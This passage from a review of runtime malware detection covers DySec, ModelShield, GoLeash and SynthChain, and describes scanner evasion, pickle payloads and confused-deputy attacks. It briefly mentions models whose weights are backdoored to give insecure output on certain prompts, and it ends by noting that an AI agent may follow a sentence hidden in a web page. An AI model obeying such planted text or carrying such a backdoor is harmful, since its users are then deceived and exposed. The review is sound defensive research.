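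*eDySec* (Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues, 2026) describes a later neural network that reached 99 percent accuracy on QUT-DV25 with only 17 features. The paper reports 82 percent fewer false positives than DySec, which implies about six in the test set, or 0.6 percent of harmless packages. But repeated work on one dataset can make a classifier better at fitting that dataset's peculiarities as well as at detecting attacks.

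In DySec's installation results, setup files were missing from 161 malicious packages and from none of the harmless ones. A missing file is weak evidence of intent, since someone may have archived an incomplete copy of a deleted package. Yet the call pattern that DySec ranks highest ends in a "no such file" error. DySec reports an F1 of 0.998 for this pattern, which can't describe the whole test set, since the full classifier reached only 0.96 there. The missing setup files affect about 2 percent of the malicious packages, so they can't explain the overall result, but they show how a classifier could learn to detect incomplete archives instead of malicious behaviour.

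The age of the packages creates a similar problem. The main collection runs from November 2021 to June 2024, and some attackers' servers had probably gone offline before the recordings were made. If a package tried to fetch its main payload from one of those servers, its trace would show a failed attack. A classifier trained on such traces might be worse at detecting attacks that succeed.

Related samples can also leak between training and test data. Attackers can publish near-copies of a package under several names, and a random split may put some in the training data and others in the test data. Mehedi and colleagues removed duplicates whose names differed only in form, such as `reverse-shell` and `reverse_shell`, but they don't report keeping each attacker's packages on the same side of the split. Holding whole families of packages out of training would measure more reliably how the detector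 handles an unfamiliar attack. The second test helps because its malicious samples were new, although new samples can still come from known families.

Half the packages in the dataset are malicious, whereas Mehedi and colleagues put the share of PyPI packages reported as malicious by July 2024 at 1.2 percent. At that rate, a detector with DySec's error rates would flag about 114 malicious packages and 316 harmless ones among 10,000, so roughly a quarter of its alerts would be correct. PyPI deletes many malicious packages once it learns of them, so the share among packages still available is presumably lower. If it were one in 1,000, only about 3 percent of DySec's alerts would be correct. With the error rates implied by eDySec, that would rise to about 14 percent, if those rates held outside the dataset.

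### How loading a model can run a program

Many machine-learning model files contain instructions as well as numbers. People who download a trained model from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, generally expect only numbers.

Model files that can run code when loaded most often use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file stores the steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call a function with arguments that the file supplies. This helps restore complicated objects, but it also lets whoever made the file call a function that opens a shell. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, stores pickle data inside its own model files. Models for TensorFlow, another framework, can include operations that read files or use the network. Some newer formats, such as SafeTensors, hold only the weights and are designed not to run code when loaded.

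Most scanners for model files search for the names of dangerous functions. An attacker can evade these scanners by choosing an unlisted function with the same effect, or by packing the file in a format that the framework can open but the scanner can't. Either way, a payload that steals a private key must still open the key file and send its contents somewhere when it runs, and both steps go through the kernel. The same applies to a package whose harmful code does not exist until the installer decodes or downloads it.

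### From calls to behaviours

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a monitor that loads each model, generates a plausible input (such as a random image for a vision model), and runs the model on it while recording system calls. ModelShield supports 17 frameworks and 36 file formats.

Loading a harmless model can generate thousands of system calls, mostly from the framework itself. ModelShield therefore wraps the framework's loading and inference functions. When one of them starts, the wrapper writes an identifier and the current phase to a kernel table, keyed by thread ID. At every system call, an eBPF probe looks up the thread in this table and labels the event with the identifier and phase. If the thread starts another thread or process, a probe copies the entry to it. So if a model opens a shell while loading and the shell opens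 a connection, the record links the connection to the loading of that model. Tracing calls to dependencies inside a running program is harder, and the next section covers it.

ModelShield then applies policy detection, in Axelsson's sense, by comparing the events with 195 patterns, each an ordered list of operations. Of these, 83 describe information theft, and the rest cover seven other classes, such as remote control, ransomware and tampering with the system. One theft pattern matches when a process opens a private key for reading, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data.

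Checking only the order of events would produce many false matches, because a model might read a system file to look up a server's address and then download weights. ModelShield therefore also checks that the `read` used the same file as the `open`, that the data went out through the same socket as the connection, and that the number of bytes sent is plausible for the number read, allowing for common encodings that make data longer. The earlier `curl` example, with 1,830 bytes read and 2,032 sent, would probably pass the size check. A plausible size does not prove that the file was sent, and a payload that compresses the data could fall outside the expected range.

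The patterns detect only behavior that someone anticipated. To find other suspicious behavior, Ali and Case gave a language model, GPT-5.5, the traces of 10,000 models that the patterns had not flagged. GPT-5.5 found one that ran an unexpected system command, and they added a pattern for it. But it also flagged a model as malicious, with high confidence, because of a routine search for Python modules.

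### What ModelShield caught and missed

Ali and Case first tested ModelShield on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models from an existing dataset. They compared it with several file scanners and two other tools, PickleBall and DynaHug. PickleBall allows only the functions that a given library's models should need, and DynaHug is an earlier system that learns from system calls.

| Tool | Runs the model? | Recall | False-positive rate |
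|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | Yes | 56.0% | 0% |
| DynaHug | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| ModelScan | No | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| PickleScan | No | 94.0% | 6.3% |
| ModelAudit | No | 97.6% | 36.1% |
| PickleBall | No | 100% | 20.2% |

DynaHug flagged everything because it had learned the normal behaviour of text-generation models and treated other kinds of model as abnormal. ModelShield raised no false alarms, but it missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Because the test included only 252 harmless files, ModelShield's true false-positive rate could still be about 1 percent.

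Of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything it classifies as harmful, and 16 of those just printed text. Four had payloads that were broken or needed missing files, four were written for Windows, and one seems to have been mislabelled. The last five needed Python packages that the test machine lacked. ModelShield detected all five once the researchers installed the packages, which raised its recall to 62 percent.

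If we exclude the mislabelled file, the broken payloads and the 23 files without harmful effects, 56 files remain. ModelShield caught 47 of them at first and 52 after the extra installations. Ali and Case stress that none of the misses was a classification error, meaning that ModelShield flagged every malicious pattern it recorded. That helps a developer decide what to fix, but it is less reassuring for someone choosing which models to allow, because even a file that runs code just to print a message contains a program that its maker hid there.

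ModelShield also detected all 29 variants in a test of published evasion techniques, which no file scanner did. However, 25 of the variants carried the same kind of payload, which reads a private SSH key. The test therefore confirms that disguising how a payload is delivered does not hide behaviour ModelShield already recognises, but it provides little evidence about whether ModelShield would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

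The most realistic evidence comes from models that people uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 from Hugging Face and 40,000 from two other sites. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those scanned there. These include the model that GPT-5.5 found after the original patterns had missed it.

Only two of the 41 were what the researchers call real-world malware. One was disguised as a language model and opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands. It had 108 downloads in three days, and Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged it. A simple size check would also have raised suspicion, because the model should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights but its file was only 10.2 kilobytes. The other, which Hugging Face's scanner had already flagged, was disguised as a small add-on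 for an existing model. It collected information about the machine and sent it out.

Most of the others look like demonstrations by security researchers. About three quarters of the 41 repository names contain "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept). Four accounts published 22 of the repositories, so there were far fewer than 41 independent attempts. ModelShield's patterns aren't learned from a training set, so this clustering can't inflate its accuracy as it might inflate DySec's. But the collection would make a poor training and test set unless researchers put all of each account's models in the same set.

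The other scanners found between 29 and 93 percent of the 41, but that comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 are the models that it and the researchers found. For a fairer check, the researchers ran all the file scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected every model that any of them flagged. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which only eight were malicious. ModelShield detected five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their payloads ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further. Eight is a tiny sample, but the 557 false alarms show that most of a scanner's alerts on a real site can be false when malicious models are rare.

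ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model and finished 90 percent of models within 35.5 seconds, so one copy could check nearly 5,000 a day. Ali and Case kept it running on Hugging Face until 19 August 2026. It detected 105 more malicious models among 224,164, again including two that they classed as real-world malware.

### Triggers that the test does not supply

A test run records only the code that executes during the run. DySec's published procedure installs a package but does not import or use it, so code that runs only when a program calls a particular function would not execute. In *Pack-A-Mal*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended an open-source tool that installs, imports and executes packages in a gVisor sandbox. However, they kept the tool's default execution time of 10 seconds, which leaves less time for delayed actions than DySec's two minutes.

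Vu and colleagues demonstrated their system on a compromised version of a library for the Solana cryptocurrency network, to which they had added another malicious component. The sandbox recorded the package's commands and network connections as it sent private keys to a test server. Because the researchers modified the package and report no detection rates, the demonstration does not establish whether their system would have caught the original attack.

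The test machine matters as much as the length of the run. A payload for Windows or macOS may do nothing on Linux, and a program compiled for Intel processors won't run directly on a Raspberry Pi's Arm processor. Mehedi and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up can miss actions that depend on the operating system, a user's input or command-line arguments. ModelShield's generated inputs could similarly miss a payload that waits for a particular word or image. Ali and Case point out that a monitored process can't detect eBPF probes the way it can detect `ptrace`. It might still recognise a test machine by other signs, such as missing personal files.

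Some harmful models would pass observation on any machine. If a model's weights make it write insecure code or give bad advice in response to certain prompts, the harm is in its output, which takes only calculation and ordinary system calls to produce.

Inspecting a file can catch some payloads that stay inactive during a test run, since a scanner can find a suspicious instruction whether or not it runs. Ali and Case therefore recommend both inspecting files and running them under observation. Running a file can help sort the scanner's many alerts, but a run with no suspicious activity is not enough to show that a file containing unexplained code is safe.

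Even a good test covers only the release it was run on. Mehedi and colleagues give the example of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models. It had published 1,284 updates since July 2023, more than one a day on average, when attackers released two compromised, credential-stealing versions on 24 March 2026. Checking the package only when a project adopted it would not have protected against those versions, so an operator would have to test each release before upgrading. DySec's data can't show how well comparing a release with the previous one would work, because it pairs each malicious package with a harmless one of similar name rather than with an earlier version of itself.

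## Tracing a system call to the dependency that made it

An operator could monitor a package after a program has adopted it, instead of testing every release. But the package then usually has no process of its own. Take a hypothetical Go program that downloads sales figures and lays them out as a text table. It uses two third-party packages, a web client called `webget` and a text formatter called `textfmt`. The web client needs the network, but the formatter only processes text, so it has no reason to open a connection. The Go compiler joins both packages and the program's own code into a single executable, which runs as one process.

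Linux normally grants rights to processes. If the program has an allowlist of system calls, the list must include `connect`, because the web client uses it. An attacker who takes over the formatter can then use `connect` as well. *PermRust* (2025), a proposal for library permissions in the language Rust, describes SELinux, AppArmor and seccomp as blind to program components for this reason. (Seccomp is a Linux facility that restricts which system calls a process can make.)

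pkg.go.dev's *A take on supply chain security in Go* sketches a finer rule, a list that gives each dependency its own permissions. The web package `chi` gets `network:read`, while `goldmark`, which converts formatted text, gets nothing. To enforce such a list, a monitor has to identify which package made each system call, and the call's arguments don't include that information.

### From a call to a package

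A running program keeps a call stack, a record of the functions that have started but not yet finished. If the compromised formatter opened a connection, the stack at that moment would look roughly like this, with the most recent function first:

```
syscall.connect              Go standard library
net.Dial                     Go standard library
example.com/textfmt.Wrap     third-party package
main.main                    the program itself
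```

*GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) describes a monitor that uses this stack to assign each call to a package. An eBPF program runs at the start of every system call and records the call's number and the addresses on the stack. An ordinary process then looks up each address in the executable's symbol table, which matches addresses to function names. Go's function names include the full path of the package, so each name identifies the package it came from.

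GoLeash then works through the stack from the most recent function. It skips the standard library, which acts on behalf of whatever calls it, and attributes the system call to the first remaining package, which is `textfmt` in the example. If the stack contains only functions from the Go runtime, which manages memory and scheduling, GoLeash ignores the system call.

Next, GoLeash sorts the call into one of 17 capabilities, which are groups of calls with similar security consequences. For example, `socket` and `connect` belong to the capability for reaching remote servers, and `open` and `read` belong to the one for reading files. Grouping calls keeps the policy short enough for a person to review, but it loses detail. A package allowed to read its own settings file can also read a private key, because GoLeash does not check the path.

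GoLeash learns a policy while an operator runs the application in a trusted environment, using its integration tests or another typical workload. It records which capabilities each package uses and the call path to each use, meaning the ordered list of packages on the stack. After a developer has reviewed the policy, GoLeash can enforce it. It accepts a call only if the package, capability and path match an entry in the policy. Otherwise it logs a violation or kills the process, depending on how the operator configured it.

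The path matters because the formatter, `textfmt`, could call the web client, `webget`, to send data. The first third-party function on the stack would then belong to `webget`, which has permission to use the network. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack. GoLeash would flag the system call because the path from `textfmt` to `webget` never appeared during its learning phase.

### The experiment

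Cesarano and colleagues knew of no dataset of malicious Go packages and could not obtain the few packages that security companies had reported. They therefore adapted attack patterns from npm and PyPI, the main package registries for JavaScript and Python, and inserted them into five widely used Go applications: Kubernetes, which manages containers; etcd, a database; CoreDNS, a name server; frp, a network proxy; and go-ethereum, which runs a node of the Ethereum network.

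The researchers first ran each application's workload to learn its policy and find which packages it used. They found 653 packages, 441 of them in Kubernetes. A tool then made five sabotaged versions for each package, 3,265 in total, each with a different malicious behaviour added to the source code of a randomly chosen function that the workload was known to run.

For comparison, the researchers merged all the capabilities they had observed in an application into one process-wide policy. The table shows how many versions each policy detected, calculated from the detection rates for each application.

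| Inserted behaviour | Versions | Process-wide policy | GoLeash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an encoded command that opens a reverse shell | 653 | 653 | 653 |
| Send system settings to a server | 653 | 0 | 648 |
| Steal information from the user's applications | 653 | 508 | 653 |
| Load a shared library into the process | 653 | 0 | 631 |
| Fetch malicious files | 653 | 0 | 646 |
| All | 3,265 | 1,161 (36%) | 3,231 (99%) |

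The paper reports overall rates of 32 and 98 percent because it averages the rates for the 25 combinations of application and behaviour, regardless of how many versions each contains.

For any one application and behaviour, the process-wide policy detected either every version or none, because the policy doesn't depend on which package contains the malicious code. Cesarano and colleagues attribute its successes to a capability for changing resource limits, which the malicious code used and the original applications did not. This suggests the policy was reacting to a side effect of the attacks. Their explanation doesn't account for why the policy missed the information stealer in etcd and go-ethereum.

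The comparison may slightly understate what ordinary process-wide filters can do, because the baseline used GoLeash's 17 broad capabilities. A seccomp filter can list individual calls and might have caught a few more attacks. But whichever calls it lists, it can't block `connect` calls from the formatter while allowing them from the web client.

GoLeash raised no false alarms. This is weak evidence about normal use, because the researchers appear to have tested each application with the same workload they used to learn its policy.

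### Disguised code

Like Ali and Case, the researchers tested whether disguising malicious code would hide it from the monitor. They took two of the behaviours, sending out system settings and fetching malicious files, and hid each in four ways: in a plugin loaded at run time, behind reflection (which lets a program choose a function while running), in a separate executable, and in C code called from Go. This produced another 5,224 versions.

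Average detection rates stayed between 92 and 100 percent. Separate executables were slightly easier to detect than undisguised code, because most packages had never started another program. C code was the hardest to detect. In frp, GoLeash detected 76.6 percent of the versions that used C to send out system settings, compared with 97.9 percent when the code was undisguised.

Cesarano and colleagues also ran Capslock, a tool that infers the capabilities of Go packages from their source code. On the two undisguised behaviours, GoLeash's detection rate was 45 to 77 percentage points higher than Capslock's, depending on the application. Capslock did relatively better against C code, but often because it flagged the use of C itself.

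The researchers still recommend using both tools, since Capslock can examine code that the workload never runs.

### Detection in three milliseconds

The researchers measured running time with separate benchmarks, repeated ten times. Four of the applications handled 10,000 requests per run. For Kubernetes, they measured how long a newly scheduled group of containers took to become ready.

| Application | Without GoLeash | With GoLeash | Increase |
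|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 17.50 s | 19.00 s | 8.6% |
| etcd | 7.09 s | 7.48 s | 5.5% |
| CoreDNS | 13.16 s | 13.74 s | 4.4% |
| frp | 0.64 s | 0.79 s | 23.4% |
| go-ethereum | 22.54 s | 23.63 s | 4.8% |

The average increase was 9.3 percent. The paper also reports a latency of about 3.2 milliseconds per system call, which is hard to reconcile with these times if the application has to wait. In etcd, a delay of 3.1 milliseconds on just one call per request would add 31 seconds to a run of 10,000 consecutive requests, but the run took only 0.39 seconds longer. The latency is therefore probably close to the time GoLeash takes to reach a verdict while the application keeps running.

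Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026), in *SysComb*, criticise GoLeash for leaving enforcement to an asynchronous process outside the kernel. An application can make many system calls in three milliseconds, so a short file could be gone before GoLeash kills its process. Killing the process also stops everything else the application was doing.

A monitor can use the stack to block calls if it pauses the program while it checks. *gomodjail* (Suda, 2026) presents a tool for Go that lets a developer mark a module as confined in the project's list of dependencies. On Linux, the tool pauses the program at calls that open files, start programs or use the network, and reads the stack through `ptrace`. If the calling function belongs to a confined module, the call fails with a permission error.

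Running a trivial container with Docker's command-line client took 124.6 milliseconds under gomodjail and 119.5 without it. A program that makes more of the intercepted calls would presumably slow down more.

### Packages that already have the rights they need

GoLeash missed 34 of the 3,265 sabotaged versions. Cesarano and colleagues explain that malicious code can escape detection if the package already uses the capabilities the code needs. A compromised `webget`, for example, could send stolen data over the path it uses for ordinary requests. The average detection rate weights every package equally, but an attacker with a choice of targets would prefer a package with broad capabilities.

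*NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) tested package-level capabilities on known attacks in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. The tool wraps each package's code so that it can reach only the language features its capabilities allow. It could have prevented 66 of 67 attacks. The exception was `node-ipc`, whose previous, harmless release already used both the file system and the network.

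Cesarano and colleagues reply that most packages give an attacker few options, since the median package in Kubernetes used only three capabilities, along a small number of paths. They suggest that later versions could check addresses and file names, or limit how often and in what order a package uses a capability. For example, a package that reads its settings once at startup could lose access to files afterwards. These checks would help, but some attacks, covered later, use only permitted operations.

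### Keeping the policy up to date

As with Forrest's stored windows, legitimate behaviour that was missing during learning causes false alarms. The GoLeash paper responds that critical cloud software usually has thorough integration tests, and that operators can try a policy on a small deployment before enforcing it everywhere. It also proposes generating unusual inputs and using Capslock to list capabilities that the tests never exercised. These steps are reasonable, but somebody has to review the gaps.

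Updates raise a harder problem, because a new release may legitimately behave differently. Cesarano and colleagues recommend revising policies after major releases, or when a changelog lists new privileged operations. They expect minor updates to need no policy change, because these mostly fix bugs or reorganise code. But GoLeash compares whole call paths, so reorganised code that adds a package to a path could cause a false alarm.

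The bigger danger is learning a new policy from a malicious release. If the malicious code runs during learning, its behaviour goes into the allowlist. It is safer to run the new release against the old policy first and have a developer examine the violations.

The same applies when a project first adopts a package. Cesarano and colleagues introduce their work with the example of a package that impersonated BoltDB, a Go database library, and connected to an attacker's server and ran the commands it received. If the impostor had made that connection during the first run, GoLeash would have recorded it as normal. A per-package list would at least show the reviewer that a database library had contacted a remote server, which a process-wide list would not.

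Other systems build this review into the update. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (2021) describes a system that requires developers to accept a package's permissions when they install it and again whenever an update changes them. In 2023, Google announced plans for *Capslock* to alert users to changed capabilities.

The review work seems manageable. Cornelissen and Balliu found that with NodeShield, developers would have to review fewer than one capability per dependency update on average, and between 0 and 13 for a new dependency. But NodeShield has only seven capabilities and ignores call paths, so GoLeash's more detailed policies may take more work to review.

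### When the stack is missing or false

GoLeash depends on the symbol table, which many production builds leave out to save space. Kubernetes omits it by default. Cesarano and colleagues reply that an operator can keep it by changing one build option. GoLeash could also be adapted to read names from the metadata Go uses to report crashes, as gomodjail already does. This metadata remains in the file even without the symbol table.

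A more serious problem is that the stack may be untrustworthy. The formatter shares its memory with the rest of the program, so code written in C or assembly can overwrite the stack. Cesarano and colleagues assume that attackers cannot tamper with stack traces, yet they also allow for attackers who use C and assembly. They show that GoLeash can often attribute calls from C code that doesn't alter the stack, but they don't test code that forges it.

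Suda is more cautious and says that gomodjail does not apply to modules that use C, assembly, reflection or Go's `unsafe` package. He also warns that a confined module can still read or write any file that another part of the program has already opened.

Cesarano and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to Java and Rust, whose stack traces also include package information. In Java, though, a package name does not always identify the dependency it came from, so *Classport* (2025) instead makes each dependency's published name and version available while the program runs.

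Python and JavaScript are harder to handle from the kernel. The native stack of a Python program is mostly the interpreter's own functions, so a monitor has to recover the Python functions from the interpreter's memory. JavaScript also relies heavily on callbacks, which often run after the function that scheduled them has left the stack. NodeShield avoids both problems by working inside the language. Native code and child processes can bypass its checks, so it treats permission to use either one as a separate capability.

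Child processes limit GoLeash too. It can identify which package started another program, but it then applies a single allowlist to the entire new process. If the formatter had permission to run a Python script, GoLeash could not distinguish between the packages inside that script.

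## Reconstructing supply-chain attacks from incomplete records

GoLeash can link a network connection to the package that opened it if both are in the same process. But a supply-chain attack can continue in another process. A malicious package may start a second program, which contacts a server, receives more code and finds credentials for the build service, the system that turns source code into releases. With those credentials, the attacker can alter the software a company ships to its customers.

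An alert about the connection may show that something is wrong, but the company can't work out from the alert alone which package to remove, which credentials to replace or whether the attacker altered a release. For that, it needs to link records from the package manager, the host, the network and the build service. A provenance graph can link processes and files on one host, but a network sensor outside the host doesn't record process IDs.

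### Seven staged attacks

Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, tested how much of an attack investigators could recover from such records. They staged seven attacks based on real incidents and released the recordings as the SynthChain dataset. Two attacks used malicious PyPI packages on Windows, two used npm packages on Linux, and one, the C++ scenario, used a trojanised Windows program. The other two involved leaked build-service credentials and a machine-learning model with a backdoor. Meanwhile, scripts generated ordinary activity, such as web browsing, file copying and software updates, at random times.

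The dataset has about 590,000 events from 11 types of telemetry, including process logs, network records and security alerts. The researchers checked the logs by hand and labelled 2,919 records that contain an indicator of compromise, a known trace of the attack such as a server's address or a package's name. These make up about 0.5 percent of all records, but the share ranges from 0.03 percent in one npm scenario to 11 percent in the C++ one.

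In the first PyPI scenario, the package fetched an image containing hidden code while it was being installed. About six minutes later, the code opened a connection to the attacker's server, and the data theft ended almost two hours after the installation. A two-minute recording like DySec's would have stopped before that connection opened.

### How the scores work

To establish what had happened, the researchers took the attackers' commands from the logs of Mythic, the program used to control the compromised machines. For actions built into the malicious code, the researchers used GPT-5.1 to suggest matching techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. Two researchers then checked these suggestions against the code and looked for techniques the model had missed.

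For the reconstruction test, they reduced each attack to a few expected steps of five possible types: installing a package, authenticating, downloading something, connecting to an outside server and sending data out. Six scenarios have four expected steps and the model scenario has three, for a total of 27. The reconstruction program used only logs from the victim's side. It applied keyword rules to tag events with a step type, and the researchers scored the result with two measures:

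step recall = expected step types found / expected step types

reconstructability = step recall × continuity

Continuity is the share of pairs of consecutive steps that are at most ten minutes apart. In one npm scenario, the program found three of the four steps, so its step recall was 0.75. If one of the two gaps between those steps had been longer than ten minutes, its continuity would have been 0.5 and its reconstructability 0.375.

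The continuity factor seems to have made no difference in practice. With all sources combined, mean reconstructability was 0.488, the same as mean step recall, and the two also match for the best single sources and the best pairs of sources. The program did much worse on a stricter test, in which it tried to connect the first event of each step to the first event of the next through a short chain of related events, such as events with the same process or network connection. It failed for all eight pairs of steps it tried, four of which were 2 to 40 minutes apart and four 1.8 to 144.8 hours apart. A reconstructability of 0.488 therefore doesn't mean that the program linked half of an attack together.

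Step recall can also overstate how much of an attack was found, because it checks only whether each type of step appears. If the rules tag a routine software update as an installation, that counts as finding the malicious installation. Signs of a first step, such as an installation or download, matched almost as many harmless events (1,541) as attack events (1,622). Requiring signs of later steps as well reduced the number of harmless time windows to investigate from 74 to 21 and kept all seven attacks among the candidates.

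### Which sources helped

The table shows how many expected steps the program found in each scenario. Syslog is a general system log, Zeek records network connections, and Suricata inspects network traffic and raises alerts. A dash means the researchers had no suitable single source or pair to test.

| Scenario | Best single source | Best pair | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI package with code hidden in an image | 1 of 4 (process log) | – | 1 of 4 |
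| PyPI package that adds itself to the startup folder | 2 of 4 (syslog) | – | 3 of 4 |
| npm package running several scripts at once | 1 of 4 (Suricata) | 2 of 4 (Zeek and syslog) | 2 of 4 |
| Two npm packages working in sequence | 2 of 4 (syslog) | 3 of 4 (Zeek and syslog) | 3 of 4 |
| Trojanised Windows program | – | – | 1 of 4 |
| Leaked build-service credentials | 1 of 4 (syslog) | – | 1 of 4 |
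| Model with a backdoor | 2 of 3 (Suricata) | 2 of 3 (Linux audit and Zeek) | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 9 of 23 (39%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the best single source recovers fewer than 40 percent of the steps and that combining two complementary sources improves reconstruction about 1.6 times. The first figure covers six scenarios, but the second covers only three. In those three, the best single sources recovered 5 of the 11 steps and the best pairs recovered 7, or 1.4 times as many. Using every available source recovered no more steps than the pairs did.

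No single source achieved 39 percent across the scenarios, because the best source varied among the process log, syslog and Suricata. An operator has to choose a source before knowing which attack will come. The average over all single sources was 26 percent.

In the three scenarios where the researchers tested Linux audit and Zeek, Linux audit found only 1 of the 11 expected steps, Zeek found 3, and together they found 4. Zeek and syslog did better in the npm scenarios because syslog recorded package installations and Zeek recorded outside connections.

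The results are too limited to judge eBPF tracing. The researchers ran Tracee, an eBPF tracing tool, only in the model scenario and did not report its results separately. In that scenario, step recall was two of three with Suricata alone, and adding Tracee and the other sources did not change it. None of the 2,919 labelled records came from Tracee.

Seven scenarios are also a very small sample. With 27 expected steps, finding one more or one fewer changes overall recall by almost four percentage points. The researchers made the attacks more representative by choosing ones whose behaviours are common in a collection of 16,272 malicious packages, but the collection doesn't indicate whether a real company's logs would have the same gaps.

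### Missing, unlinked and ambiguous evidence

The researchers group the failures into three kinds. The simplest is a missing phase, where part of the attack leaves no usable evidence in the logs. Ten of the 47 detailed steps in the attackers' full timelines left no labelled indicator. Nine involved commands that ran only in memory, and encryption hid the content of the tenth. The ten include the only step in which an attacker obtained credentials. A complete system-call trace might have recorded some of these steps.

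Attribution is broken when the logs contain evidence of two steps but nothing that reliably links them. In the second PyPI scenario, the host's logs recorded the package's change to the startup folder, but the program could not link an outside connection to that change. As future work, Tan and colleagues propose using an eBPF probe, which can help because it can record which process opened each connection.

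An event is ambiguous when it could be either part of the attack or ordinary activity. In the trojanised-program scenario, the logs recorded connections to outside addresses but not how much data went out or what it contained, so an investigator could not tell whether the program had stolen anything.

The researchers' audit traced most of the missed steps to the rules, rather than to inadequate records as these categories suggest. They checked the raw logs for the 14 expected steps that the program had missed with all sources combined. For 10 of them, including the connection in the second PyPI scenario, the logs contained the evidence but the rules overlooked it. The other four, which all involved sending data out, were ambiguous. With rules that caught the 10 overlooked steps, recall would have been 23 of 27, or 85 percent.

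In the first PyPI scenario, the program's keyword rules found only the installation. Investigators reading the same logs noticed 73 Python processes running from the malicious package's folder. Some of these processes used SSH, a protocol for remote access, without going through a normal SSH program. These clues, which the rules did not use, connect the installation to the attacker's server.

Combining sources may still be worthwhile, because the audit examined all the logs together and did not test what each could reveal alone. Given the audit's findings, though, an operator with a low reconstruction score should check the rules before paying for more telemetry.

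### FuseChain and the top 500 events

A program could also learn what is normal instead of relying on keyword rules. *FuseChain* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts data from every source into events of the same form, such as a process connecting to an address at a certain time. A neural network keeps a summary of the past interactions of each process, file or address. It trains on the first 70 percent of a recording by learning to distinguish real interactions from copies with a randomly chosen target. The system then scores each later event by the network's prediction error, as Velox does.

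The researchers tested FuseChain on SynthChain, which members of their group had made. Across the seven scenarios, FuseChain's AUROC was 0.638, compared with 0.541 to 0.553 for simpler methods that used the same combined sources. A detector that used only security alerts reached 0.948, but only three scenarios had such alerts.

On average, 19 percent of the 500 events FuseChain ranked highest contained an attack indicator. This is a modest gain over random selection, because such events made up an average of 13 percent of the test portions. FuseChain did worse than random selection in the first PyPI scenario and the build-credentials scenario. One likely reason in the PyPI scenario is that 37 percent of the events in the training portion were related to the attack, so the network may have learned to treat the attack as normal.

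Training on six scenarios and testing on the seventh raised the share to 55 percent. Tan and colleagues caution that this isn't a strict comparison, because they chose the models differently and the scenarios vary widely in how many attack events they contain.

FuseChain's other measure is the share of attack stages represented in the top 500 events. It uses seven broad stages and counts only those that left an indicator, so stages without one do not lower the score. The mean was 0.524 in the main test, although another table in the paper gives 0.405 for what appears to be the same measure. Many of the top events were near-copies of each other, and limiting repeated patterns raised the share from 0.524 to 0.655 without changing the detector, which seems an easy and useful improvement.

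The paper's most prominent result is less convincing. A small classifier predicts the attack stage of each event, and training it separately from the anomaly detector, rather than jointly, raised stage recall from 0.369 to 0.881. But the higher score counts a stage as found if the classifier assigns it to any of the top 500 events, even a harmless one. A classifier that assigned every stage at least once among those events would score 1.0, even if the labels were wrong. By their true labels, the events covered only 0.476 of the stages. The paper does not report how often the classifier's stage labels were correct.

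### HetHunt and evidence for analysts

An analyst may still have to search thousands of recorded events after a correct alert about a package. *Operational Runtime Behavior Mining for Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (Tan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents HetHunt, which ranks the individual interactions in a package's run, such as writing a file or contacting a server. HetHunt analyses one package at a time, so the paper does not test whether an investigator can trace an attack from a package to a build service.

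HetHunt first trains a graph neural network to predict whether a package is malicious. A second network estimates how much each interaction contributed to the prediction, and rules remove routine activity such as contact with package registries. The remaining interactions get the score

suspiciousness = importance × (1 + α × rarity)

where rarity is higher for interactions that few harmless packages have, and α sets how much it counts. The average score of a package's top interactions determines its own rank.

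On QUT-DV25, HetHunt's AUROC was 0.876, and all of its 100 highest-ranked packages were malicious. Rarity alone achieved 0.869, and its top 100 packages were also all malicious. Without rarity, HetHunt's AUROC fell to 0.279, which is below chance. The neural networks therefore added little to the ranking of packages on this dataset. A random forest using the dataset's original features reached 0.9997, but it only scores packages and doesn't identify which interactions to inspect.

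Adding rarity made HetHunt better at choosing packages, but the interactions it selected became less useful for working out what to look for in them. The researchers examined the top five interactions for each of 50 packages. Before the rarity adjustment, about half of the 250 interactions showed a recognisable behaviour, such as a network connection during installation. Afterwards, all 250 gave only general context.

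QUT-DV25 stores summaries instead of full events, which is part of the problem. For example, security researchers had reported that the package `10Cent10` connected to a particular address and gave an attacker remote control. HetHunt highlighted a network connection during the package's installation, but the dataset had replaced the address with a code. An analyst could see that the behaviour fitted the report but could not confirm that the address was the same.

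The researchers also tested HetHunt on OSPTrack, a collection of 9,758 package runs that preserves addresses, file paths and commands. Its AUROC was only 0.649. With the alert threshold set to allow false-positive rates of up to 10 percent, it detected none of the 397 malicious packages in the test set. About two thirds of the highlighted interactions in the inspected sample included specific details, but most of these showed only a package reading its own files.

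Larger OSPTrack recordings were not more useful for finding attacks. HetHunt's AUROC was 0.837 on the third of test packages with the fewest recorded interactions and 0.517 on the middle third. The third with the most interactions contained only harmless packages, and much of their activity probably came from installing dependencies.

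## Linking an agent's instructions to its system calls

Investigators who trace a suspicious action to an AI agent still have to find out which instruction led to it. The agent may have been carrying out its user's request or following a sentence hidden in a web page. System calls don't reveal the instruction, but the agent's traffic with its model often does. Most agents use a model on a provider's server. Each request contains the user's task and much of what the agent has read since, and each reply can contain the next command to run. A monitor that records this traffic alongside the system calls can compare the agent's instructions with its actions.

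### Joining the two records

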